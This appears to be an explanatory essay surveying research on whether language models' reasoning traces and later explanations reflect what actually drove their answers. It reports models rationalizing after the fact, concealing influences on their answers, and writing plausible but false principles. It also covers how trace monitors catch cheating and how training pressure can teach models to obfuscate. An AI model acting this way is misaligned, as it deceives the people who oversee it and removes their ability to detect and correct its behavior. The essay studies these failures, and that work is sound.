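Hint tests can reveal an omission, but they don't show whether the steps a model did write affected its answer. Researchers test this by altering the trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. According to Young's summary of their results, how much the answer depended on the trace varied a lot from task to task.

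In a more recent version of this test, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, perhaps by turning a 2 into a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, then deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If they had instead shown the model the altered trace and asked for the answer in a new message, it could have ignored the trace and solved the question again.

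The model can then carry on as if the step were still correct, explicitly correct the error ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7"), or follow the error to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | Easy arithmetic | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
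| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any interference, Gemma correctly answered 86.5% of the arithmetic questions, 74.8% of the knowledge questions and 57.9% of the hard reasoning questions. So it relied most on its written steps where it was least accurate. On easy arithmetic, it nearly always reached the correct answer despite the false step, which suggests that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

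The three columns aren't strictly comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the arithmetic questions and statements in the others. To check whether this mattered, they also ran the missing combinations. False statements in easy arithmetic misled Gemma 6.5% of the time, while false numbers in hard arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time, so difficulty seems to matter much more than the type of change. The results on the knowledge questions are consistent with this. Those questions all had the same format and the same kinds of alteration, but the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

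The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for knowledge and 0% for arithmetic, so the tasks rank in the same order but the differences between them are smaller. DeepSeek's model, whose reasoning came from reinforcement learning, also doesn't fit the pattern well, because it rarely followed an error on any task.

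All three models are also tiny by current standards. Difficulty is relative to the model, so most questions may be easy for a more capable one, which would then rely on its trace less often. A later section discusses this trend.

A deeper limitation is that the model didn't write the altered step. A good reasoner will correct a false statement they find in their notes, and this doesn't show that they weren't using the notes. Likewise, a model that recovers from a planted error may have been relying on the original, correct step. Jia and Mu also say that they measure how tightly the text constrains the answer, and that this doesn't show whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. A model might follow every written step and still have written those steps for a reason it never mentioned.

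### Answers fixed before the trace begins

If the AI had already settled on "wait" when it started writing, the trace would be an after-the-fact argument for that answer. Several studies from 2026 look for this with a probe, a small program trained to predict the model's answer from its activations.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations of five small models from just before they began reasoning. The models had to judge, for example, whether a sentence about sports was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the four tasks, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. This fits Jia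 and Mu's finding that models rely on their written steps when the problem is hard.

The researchers then pushed the model's activations toward the opposite answer while it wrote. This technique, called steering, often changed the answer, and the trace sometimes changed to support the new one. One model had to judge whether a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi was plausible. It gave a true premise and the right answer without steering, but when steered it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, a model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

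Cox and colleagues steered every word, including the final answer, so they can't tell whether they changed an early decision or directly changed the answer. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their traces. But an early decision isn't necessarily final. When the researchers substituted a misleading trace, every model changed more than half its answers on the task of spotting anachronisms, where probes could predict the answer almost perfectly.

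These were not reasoning models, and steering had little effect when Cox and colleagues tried it on one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that were deciding whether to call a tool. A probe could predict the decision, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often rationalized the reversed decision in its trace.

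Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they compared a probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to stop there, and with the judgment of another model that had read only the text so far. On easier exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the model reading the text couldn't identify the answer until later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 was, by the probe's estimate, over 90% confident of its answer before it began writing. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for R1, which suggests the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

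A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the next word, though. When a trace discusses several candidates, the activations just before a candidate's name must contain whatever the model needs to write that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes at the moment before a small model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the name about to appear with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained to predict the final answer, was 22.1% accurate, compared with about 19% for guessing. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate, and the researchers couldn't tell which of the changes was responsible.

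This objection has less force against probes that Cox and colleagues applied before the trace, when the model wasn't about to name an answer. But predicting an answer doesn't prove that the model has decided on it. Someone who knows a judge well might predict the ruling from the opening statements, even though different evidence might still have changed it. The decision also appears late in some cases. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, probes scored at most 0.68 over the first three-quarters of the trace, no better than predictions from the text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

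Reasoning models often write phrases like "Wait, but actually", which look like a change of mind (this "wait" is unrelated to the verdict "wait"). Boppana and colleagues found that R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization about twice as often per step when the probe wasn't confident from start to finish, so these phrases aren't purely for show. But they didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before a jump in the answer's probability, when the model is usually exploring alternatives, from one that comes afterwards, when it is usually double-checking. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a shift only if the model also materially revises its plan, for example by switching method. That seems a sensible rule for the council's trace as well.

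Even a reasoning trace that doesn't reveal its answer early may have been written to fit that answer. Developers sometimes create training material by giving a model a question and its answer and asking for reasoning that connects them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more predictable each word of such a trace becomes when the answer is visible. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words the trace shared with the answer. But it also made the model's word choices depend more on the answer, possibly because the model had to keep track of what it was avoiding.

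### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often fail to mention hints but dispute that this necessarily makes their reasoning traces unfaithful. Any trace has to leave things out. Hint tests label a trace unfaithful if it never mentions the hint, even though it may be incomplete without containing anything false.

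They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three types of hint, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. They then replaced the failed traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The traces had therefore influenced those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

Next, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces ending in the hinted answer would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, the estimate reached almost 90% at *k* = 16. They take the increase with *k* as a sign that the models were often using the hint without writing it down.

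The 90% figure is easy to misread. If every trace has the same independent chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in *k* traces is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 13% and *k* = 16, the chance that at least one trace mentions the hint is 89%. A model could therefore reach the headline figure while omitting the hint from about seven traces in eight, and the council has only one trace. The other two small models stayed below 50%. The result barely rose with *k* for hints in metadata or marked with black squares, though a larger reasoning model improved on all three types.

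Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference between hints is evidence against luck, since lucky mentions should accumulate for every type. But a hint with almost no chance of a mention would also produce a nearly flat line. Their judge was also weak, as only 36% of the traces it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the dots test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, but false alarms can accumulate quickly when a single mention in 16 traces is enough to count.

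Their best evidence comes from mixing questions and traces. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The model wrote the old trace without the hint and the new trace with it, but the new trace doesn't mention the hint.

direct effect = p(hinted question, old trace) − p(plain question, old trace)

indirect effect = p(plain question, new trace) − p(plain question, old trace)

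Suppose the AI gives "wait" a probability of 40% with the plain question and the old trace. Adding the hint raises this to 45%, while swapping in the new trace raises it to 85%. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the text of the trace, even though the text never mentions the hint. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every task. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the subtler black squares.

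This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a trace with a missing hint played no part in producing the answer, but it is less reassuring for the council. Suppose the order of the options made the AI write down five arguments for waiting and one for settling, and those arguments then produced the verdict. Every sentence in the trace could be true, but a reader would never learn why the arguments were so one-sided. A record has to include anything that made a difference to the verdict, and the hints in these tests did, because researchers count only the ones that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace that leaves out such an influence need not be false, but it would still fail as a record.

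### A long trace that ends in "wait"

Suppose the operator gives the council's experts the original trace, several thousand words long, and lets them rerun the AI.

The experts could first test the order of the options by asking the question 200 times as the council put it and 200 times with the options reversed. If "wait" came up 150 times in one order and 60 in the other, the order clearly matters, and the experts could check whether any of the traces mention it. If the counts were 150 and 148, they could largely dismiss the order as an explanation. Repeating the question helps them distinguish an effect of the order from chance switches in the answer. But the experts can test only the cues they think of, and they can't remove a habit from training, such as a preference for cautious-sounding answers, by editing the question. Each run also produces a new trace, so the results show how the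 AI tends to answer this question but are weaker evidence about the run that gave the council its verdict.

Altering the trace brings the experts closer to that run, because they can start from the original text. They could change the sentence about recalling a colony to say that recall is easy, cut the trace there, and let the AI continue 100 times. For comparison, they would need 100 continuations from the same place with the original sentence. If "settle" came up 5 times with the original sentence and 60 times with the altered one, the argument about irreversible mistakes probably helped produce the verdict, as it appears to. If both counts were 5, the argument may have had no effect. The counts could also match because the AI noticed that the altered sentence was false, which the experts could see from its continuations, or because other arguments in the trace were enough without this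 one. Testing that last possibility would require removing several arguments together, and a long trace has a great many combinations.

The experts could also stop the trace at various points and make the AI answer immediately. This would help them find out whether the AI needs its trace for the star question. They can't tell in advance, because Jia and Mu judged difficulty by how often a model gets the right answer, and nobody can do that for this question. If the AI chose "wait" 55% of the time at the start and 95% after the paragraph on irreversible mistakes, that paragraph would be a good place to look for what decided the verdict. If it already chose "wait" 95% of the time before the first sentence, the thousands of words that followed would be mostly justification, and the experts would have to look for the cause in the question, the training or the activations.

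## How training and growing ability change what the written reasoning shows

Whether the council's AI needs its trace depends on how much it can work out without writing anything down. The design of language models limits this, which is the main reason to expect a trace to be informative. But newer models can do far more without writing than older ones.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

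A model's layers run in a fixed order, so nothing computed at layer 60 can go back to layer 1. Suppose a model has 100 layers and is working on a problem in which each step needs the result of the previous one. However long the question is, the model gets only 100 rounds of calculation before it has to choose a token. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers. The longest possible chain is therefore

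rounds = layers × (written tokens + 1)

A 100-layer model that answers immediately has 100 rounds of computation. If it writes 500 tokens first, it has 50,100. Only the chosen token gets from the last layer back to the first, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information. A long calculation therefore has to pass through these tokens, which people can read.

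*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) calls this lucky, since models could have done their hardest reasoning in a form nobody can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and warns that this opportunity may be fragile. That purpose is less demanding than the council's, because a monitor needs to find only one incriminating sentence, whereas a record has to include everything that affected the verdict.

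The argument also applies only to steps that have to happen one after another. A model can do a great deal of work in parallel in a single pass without meaningful text. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 77% of competition math problems right when it had to answer immediately. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Astra didn't write those numbers, so they gave it more room to calculate but no extra sequential steps. The gains on most other tests were small or absent, and accuracy on one test fell. Still, some of the benefit of an ordinary trace could come from the extra room it provides rather than from its content.

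### Measuring what a model can do without a trace

The same researchers' earlier study, *Think Fast* (June 2026), compares models with people. It gives a model questions from a few dozen tests and makes it answer without reasoning in writing. The researchers estimate how long each question would take a person, then fit a curve to the model's success rate:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *a* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, which the researchers call the model's time horizon, is the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. One of the researchers' fits for Astra gives an *h* of about 19 minutes and an *a* of about 0.55. On that curve, Astra would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and about 22% of tasks that take three hours.

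*Think Fast* put the horizon of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, at 3 minutes. The researchers predicted from the trend between 2019 and April 2026 that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only a few months later, they roughly estimated that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

That range depends heavily on judgment. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, and a curve can't show where success falls off if the model rarely fails. A plain fit to the short-answer tests gives 2.5 hours. The researchers therefore added ten invented tests, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. It is reasonable to assume that Astra can't do four days of work without writing anything, but the number of invented tests is arbitrary. With three of them, lasting 4,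 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra nearly always passed gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low.

The raw scores, which don't depend on the curve, improved greatly. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without a reasoning trace.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
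| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the one before, but it failed most of the sudokus. The two models answered under slightly different instructions, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one on the pattern puzzles.

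OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On math competition problems, the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that Astra's training may have included some of the problems, which would inflate Astra's figure.

A horizon of half an hour doesn't mean that Astra silently deliberates for half an hour. A person may spend that time recalling a formula or trying dead ends, which a model that has absorbed the formula can skip. The tests also consist mainly of questions with right answers. They show that models need to write less than they used to, but they don't measure how much of the star question an AI could settle before it starts writing.

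### What Astra's traces leave out

OpenAI tests how informative traces are by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first model did. In some tests, the experimenters plant a cue, and the monitor judges whether it changed the answer. The monitor sees the trace, the actions and final answer, or all three. Its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

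Under ordinary conditions, monitors that saw only the trace did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The shorter traces often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitors needed. When Astra wrote longer traces, most of the difference disappeared. This fits the idea that Astra often doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

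In two tests, though, one on health questions and one on destructive actions, the gap remained even when the traces were long. The planted cue shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but each trace contained what looked like an independent reason for its answer. This is a more serious problem for the council than a short trace, because the council can at least see that a trace is short.

On the same health questions, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than its predecessor's, so the page the council receives could sometimes disclose an influence that the trace omits. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra's writing is more compressed. People can usually follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning.

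### Why models write down less

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives three reasons why the company can rely less and less on traces. First, better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, has made models much more capable without written reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, much of which developers have to supervise.

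The effect of pretraining is the best supported of these. Developers measure its success by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Developers are unlikely to stop lowering perplexity, because they do it to make models more capable at almost everything. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

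This is a forecast, and Astra's results can't confirm it for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) introduced Astra's successor on November 17. Neither that model nor a competitor such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 necessarily has the same weaknesses.

Astra's design has caused a more heated argument. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), The Information reported two days before the release that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. If a 100-layer model ran every layer three times, it would have 300 rounds of computation per token and could follow a chain of steps three times as long without writing anything. Marcus warned in *Red Alert* (2026) that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible.

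OpenAI doesn't think recurrent depth is the cause. In the system card, it says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, and "fairly confident" that nobody put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI, attributing the wider drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

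Mowshowitz accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that growing ability explains much of the decline, but he doubts that ability explains all of it. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. He also points to an OpenAI paper from March 2026, which found that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their traces. Astra's control instead increased during that training. He suggests that the training data may now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring traces.

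His estimate of 5 to 9 minutes is informal, and the 30-minute figure may be inflated, so the unexplained part of the decline could be smaller than he thinks. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the repeated layers and compare the traces, which outsiders can't do with Astra. OpenAI did find that some changes in architecture improve reasoning done without a written trace, so a later model that used much more recurrent depth could strengthen the case for Marcus's warning.

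### What happens when developers grade the trace

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If the grader scores only the result, a clumsy or unflattering reasoning trace doesn't lower the score. But if the grader also rewards traces that read well, the model will learn to write them, whether or not they match how it reached the answer.

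Suppose a developer wants its AI to be even-handed and gives higher scores to reasoning traces that discuss both sides. An AI that leans strongly toward caution could learn to write three paragraphs for settling and three for waiting, and still answer "wait" every time. Its traces might have recorded how it reached its answers, but the developer's scoring would have turned them into justifications and made the AI's bias harder to find.

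*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker model can catch a stronger one cheating on coding tasks by reading its trace. Because traces are so useful, there is a strong temptation to penalize the model in training whenever the monitor catches it, but Korbak explains that using the monitor as a reward makes the traces less trustworthy. He adds that training can also affect the trace indirectly. The same weights produce the trace and the final answer, so training an AI to sound careful in its answers may make its traces sound careful too. This is why Pachocki worries about reasoning that is mixed with supervised messages.

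Not every kind of training on traces has to do this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output, without any grader judging how it reads. The quantity they use is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the trace

In the earlier example, where the AI answers "wait" 73% of the time and "settle" 27%, the uncertainty is about 0.84 bits, so a trace that made the answer certain would provide that much information. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose traces had become less informative, and monitoring improved in every case.

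A trace could also score the full 0.84 bits by opening with "the answer is wait" and explaining nothing, which would reveal the output but not its causes. Bakker and Anwar did find that, in models with undamaged traces, their training made the final answer depend more on the trace, so the models probably weren't just announcing their conclusions. The method looks promising, but the council would still need tests of what caused its verdict.

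### Summaries in place of traces

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning trace from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to supervise the trace. Customers who read traces would complain about rude, confused or embarrassing passages, which would give the company a reason to train the model not to write them. A lesser motive was to stop competitors from training models on the traces.

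The trace is more trustworthy if nobody has shaped it for readers, but the council has to read it. The council would normally get a summary, which can be accurate about the main argument and still omit the half-sentence in which the AI noticed that the chair favored waiting. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were on long simulated hacking tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra. The council's experts would need the original text, and the developer would have to avoid shaping future traces in response to what the experts found in this one.

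### Surveying the arguments and weighing them

The star question has two parts that need different amounts of writing. The AI has to collect and work through the arguments, then decide which ones would prevail with people who had reflected for long enough.

A person might spend weeks on the survey, so even a model like Astra probably has to do much of it in text. Whether a colony could be called back depends on travel times, which depend on distances and speeds, and the consequences of the founders' mistakes depend on all of these. Since models rely on their written steps mostly when a problem is hard for them, there is a good chance that this part of the trace shows reasoning the model actually used. It is less informative about arguments the model never wrote down, because the model can pass over a consideration without mentioning it.

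Weighing the arguments can be much quicker. Suppose the survey ends with two arguments for waiting, with strengths of 6 and 4, and one for settling, with a strength of 8. The argument for settling is that a disaster could destroy humanity while it has only one home. Counted equally, the arguments favor waiting by 10 to 8. If the disaster argument gets 1.5 times the weight, they favor settling by 12 to 10. The model can compute a weighted sum like this in a few steps, because it can do the multiplications in parallel and then add the results. The weighing could easily happen between the last word of the survey and the word "wait".

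The trace might then contain an excellent survey of all the arguments, followed by "on balance, people would probably wait". It would leave out how much weight each argument received, and in this example the weights decide the verdict. The weights are also the part of the answer that most needs support, because the council asked what people would come to care about after long reflection.

The operator could tell the AI to write down a weight for each argument before it answers. Experts could then test the weights by altering them, as they would any other step in the trace. Without this instruction, the council could still ask the AI the next day how heavily it had weighed each argument, but by then the AI would already have given its verdict, "wait".

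## Explanations a model writes after it has answered

Suppose a council member comes back the next day and asks how heavily the AI weighed the risk that a disaster could destroy humanity on its only planet. The AI replies that it took the risk very seriously, but that people who had reflected for long enough would care more about irreversible mistakes. This reply is an after-the-fact explanation, which is text a model writes after it has answered to say why it gave that answer. The page of reasons below the word "wait" is another.

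### What the model has to go on

The AI writes its reply from the conversation so far, as it writes any other text. It has no log of yesterday's calculation to look up.

Some of what happened yesterday is still available to the model. If its weights haven't changed, it computes practically the same activations for the original question as it did the first time, and it can draw on them while it writes the explanation. But if the product has discarded the reasoning trace, the arguments in it are gone. The random draws that selected each token leave only the tokens. If the developer has updated the model overnight, a different model will be explaining the verdict.

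Nothing in the procedure makes the model use what is available, either. It can write an explanation that sounds right entirely from general knowledge of space travel and of how people argue. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that the explanations models give when asked are often plausible but may have no relationship to the computation behind the decision. If the operator replaced "wait" with "settle" in the stored conversation, the model might notice that it was unlikely to have written "settle", but nothing would require it to check. It might well defend "settle", as people in the park defended moral opinions they had never expressed.

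### Leaving out a reason that is in the trace

A truthful explanation should be easiest to give when the trace states the reason in plain words. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, created such cases with three open-weight reasoning models. They chose 50 requests for lists in which a particular item almost always appears. For example, Albert Einstein almost always appears in lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's trace, worded as the model's own thought, saying that it should leave Einstein out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

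More than 99% of answers included the expected item without the inserted sentence, but the models usually left the item out when the sentence was present. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing, and another model judged whether each reply gave the inserted reason and presented it as the answering model's own.

| Model | Extreme reason: item still listed | Extreme reason: disclosed | Plausible reason: item still listed | Plausible reason: disclosed |
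|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

In the extreme cases, an average of 92% of replies across the three models didn't disclose the reason. The models typically gave a respectable one instead, such as that they had wanted a range of scientific fields.

Some of the other figures may be too low. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 answers with inserted reasoning, which would include those where the item was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. If so, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the cases where it had dropped the item, rather than 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so it doesn't change the main finding.

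Qwen3-235B's results are the most informative. It disclosed the plausible reason four times as often as the extreme one, although both appeared in the same place in the same kind of trace. Lack of access can't easily explain that difference. More likely, training had made some reasons much more acceptable to write than others. This is a problem for the council, because the influences it most needs to hear about, such as a wish to please the chair, are also embarrassing to admit.

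The experiment may exaggerate the problem. In a case study on a list of American presidents, Hao and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 that its trace was private and that users couldn't see it without permission, so a model that doesn't mention the trace could be following instructions. When they put the same text in the user's message instead, the model readily said it had left out Abraham Lincoln because the user told it to.

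### The gap between the trace and the answer

Nobody had asked the models in Young's hint tests to explain themselves. His keyword count found the hint far more often in traces than in final answers, but the averages don't show how often a single response mentioned it in one place and not the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 responses that followed a misleading hint:

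| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The answer mentioned the hint in about 37% of cases where the trace did, and in only about 4% of cases where it didn't. So with these models, someone who already had the trace would learn almost nothing new about the hint from the answer, though the health tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models may sometimes be different.

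Where responses mentioned the hint depended a good deal on its type. When a professor had supposedly endorsed the wrong option, 58.8% of responses mentioned the professor in both the reasoning trace and the final answer. When the hint was that the model itself had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, 72.2% mentioned this only in the trace. People openly cite an expert's opinion as a reason, but having chosen an option before is a weak reason to choose it again. However, the models disclosed leaked answer keys in their final answers more often than they disclosed their own earlier choices, so they weren't simply hiding whatever sounded bad.

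Some of these omissions may not be concealment. The models were told to select one answer to each multiple-choice question, so they could reasonably reply with little more than a letter. Traces are also much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain by chance the common words included among the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation". The differences between models are harder to explain this way, since all 12 had the same questions. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash (though some of Step's answers may have been cut short). Young hypothesizes, but didn't test, that training which rewards only the final answer may teach a model to keep suspicious-looking material out of that answer.

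### Explanations that help people predict a model

A reader can learn a lot from an incomplete explanation. If the AI says it answered "wait" because nobody could call a colony back, the council might expect it to answer "settle" about a colony on the Moon, which people could evacuate. If that prediction is right, and the council wouldn't have made it without the explanation, the council has learned something about the AI.

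Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and guesses how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

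gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means they removed 30% of the errors the predictor would otherwise have made. A gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative gain means they made it worse.

One of their examples concerns a woman in an entry-level sales job. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's main stated reason was that she had been there less than three years. Claude's explanation emphasized her low pay for her age and education. In the altered version, she had been there three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave, as their explanations implied. When the researchers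 swapped the two explanations, all five predictors guessed wrong about both models.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some of the best available in January 2026, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Except for the ethics questions, they took the altered versions from existing datasets, choosing cases that differed from the original in at most two respects. Editing one detail at a time instead can produce implausible people, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and even a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have reached only 78%.

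This is good evidence that models' explanations are informative. It is weaker evidence about explanations given after the answer, because the researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer and reported the combined results. The gains are also averages. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

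An explanation can also help predict a model's other answers even if the answer it explains is wrong. Models reported high, medium or low confidence in each answer. Explanations given with high confidence improved the predictors' accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for low confidence. But the high-confidence answers were right only 57% of the time, while the few low-confidence ones were right 68% of the time. If the council's AI behaved the same way, a confident explanation would be more useful for predicting what the AI will say next, but not for predicting what people would conclude.

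### A dilemma with the sexes swapped

Explanations helped least on moral questions. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on dilemmas about self-driving cars. At that rate, a predictor that was wrong about 30 dilemmas in 100 without explanations would still be wrong about 28 with them. Mayne and colleagues note that an earlier study by Matton and colleagues also found models' explanations less faithful on ethical issues.

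In one dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, which will kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have matching jobs. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that the number of deaths was the same either way, and that swerving would require an active maneuver and create a new hazard for people outside the car's path. It also wrote that keeping to the current course was "generally preferred" and that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they cross illegally.

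The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Every reason GPT-5.2 had given still favored the barrier, but this time it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also chose to swerve, although it had defended its original choice with a principle against taking active measures to harm people. In both versions, both models chose the outcome in which the women lived.

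The sex of the victims may well have decided GPT-5.2's choices, with the principle written to justify them. But the researchers took only one answer from each model to each version, and they selected this example from a large set. If GPT-5.2 had been choosing at random, it would have picked the barrier first and then the swerve a quarter of the time. Repeating each version 100 times would show whether sex or chance decided. If GPT-5.2 chose the barrier 90 times with men in the car and 10 times with women in it, sex would clearly be the cause. If it chose the barrier about 50 times in both versions, its choice would have been arbitrary. In either case, its explanation would be false, because it presents a firm principle that the model doesn't follow.

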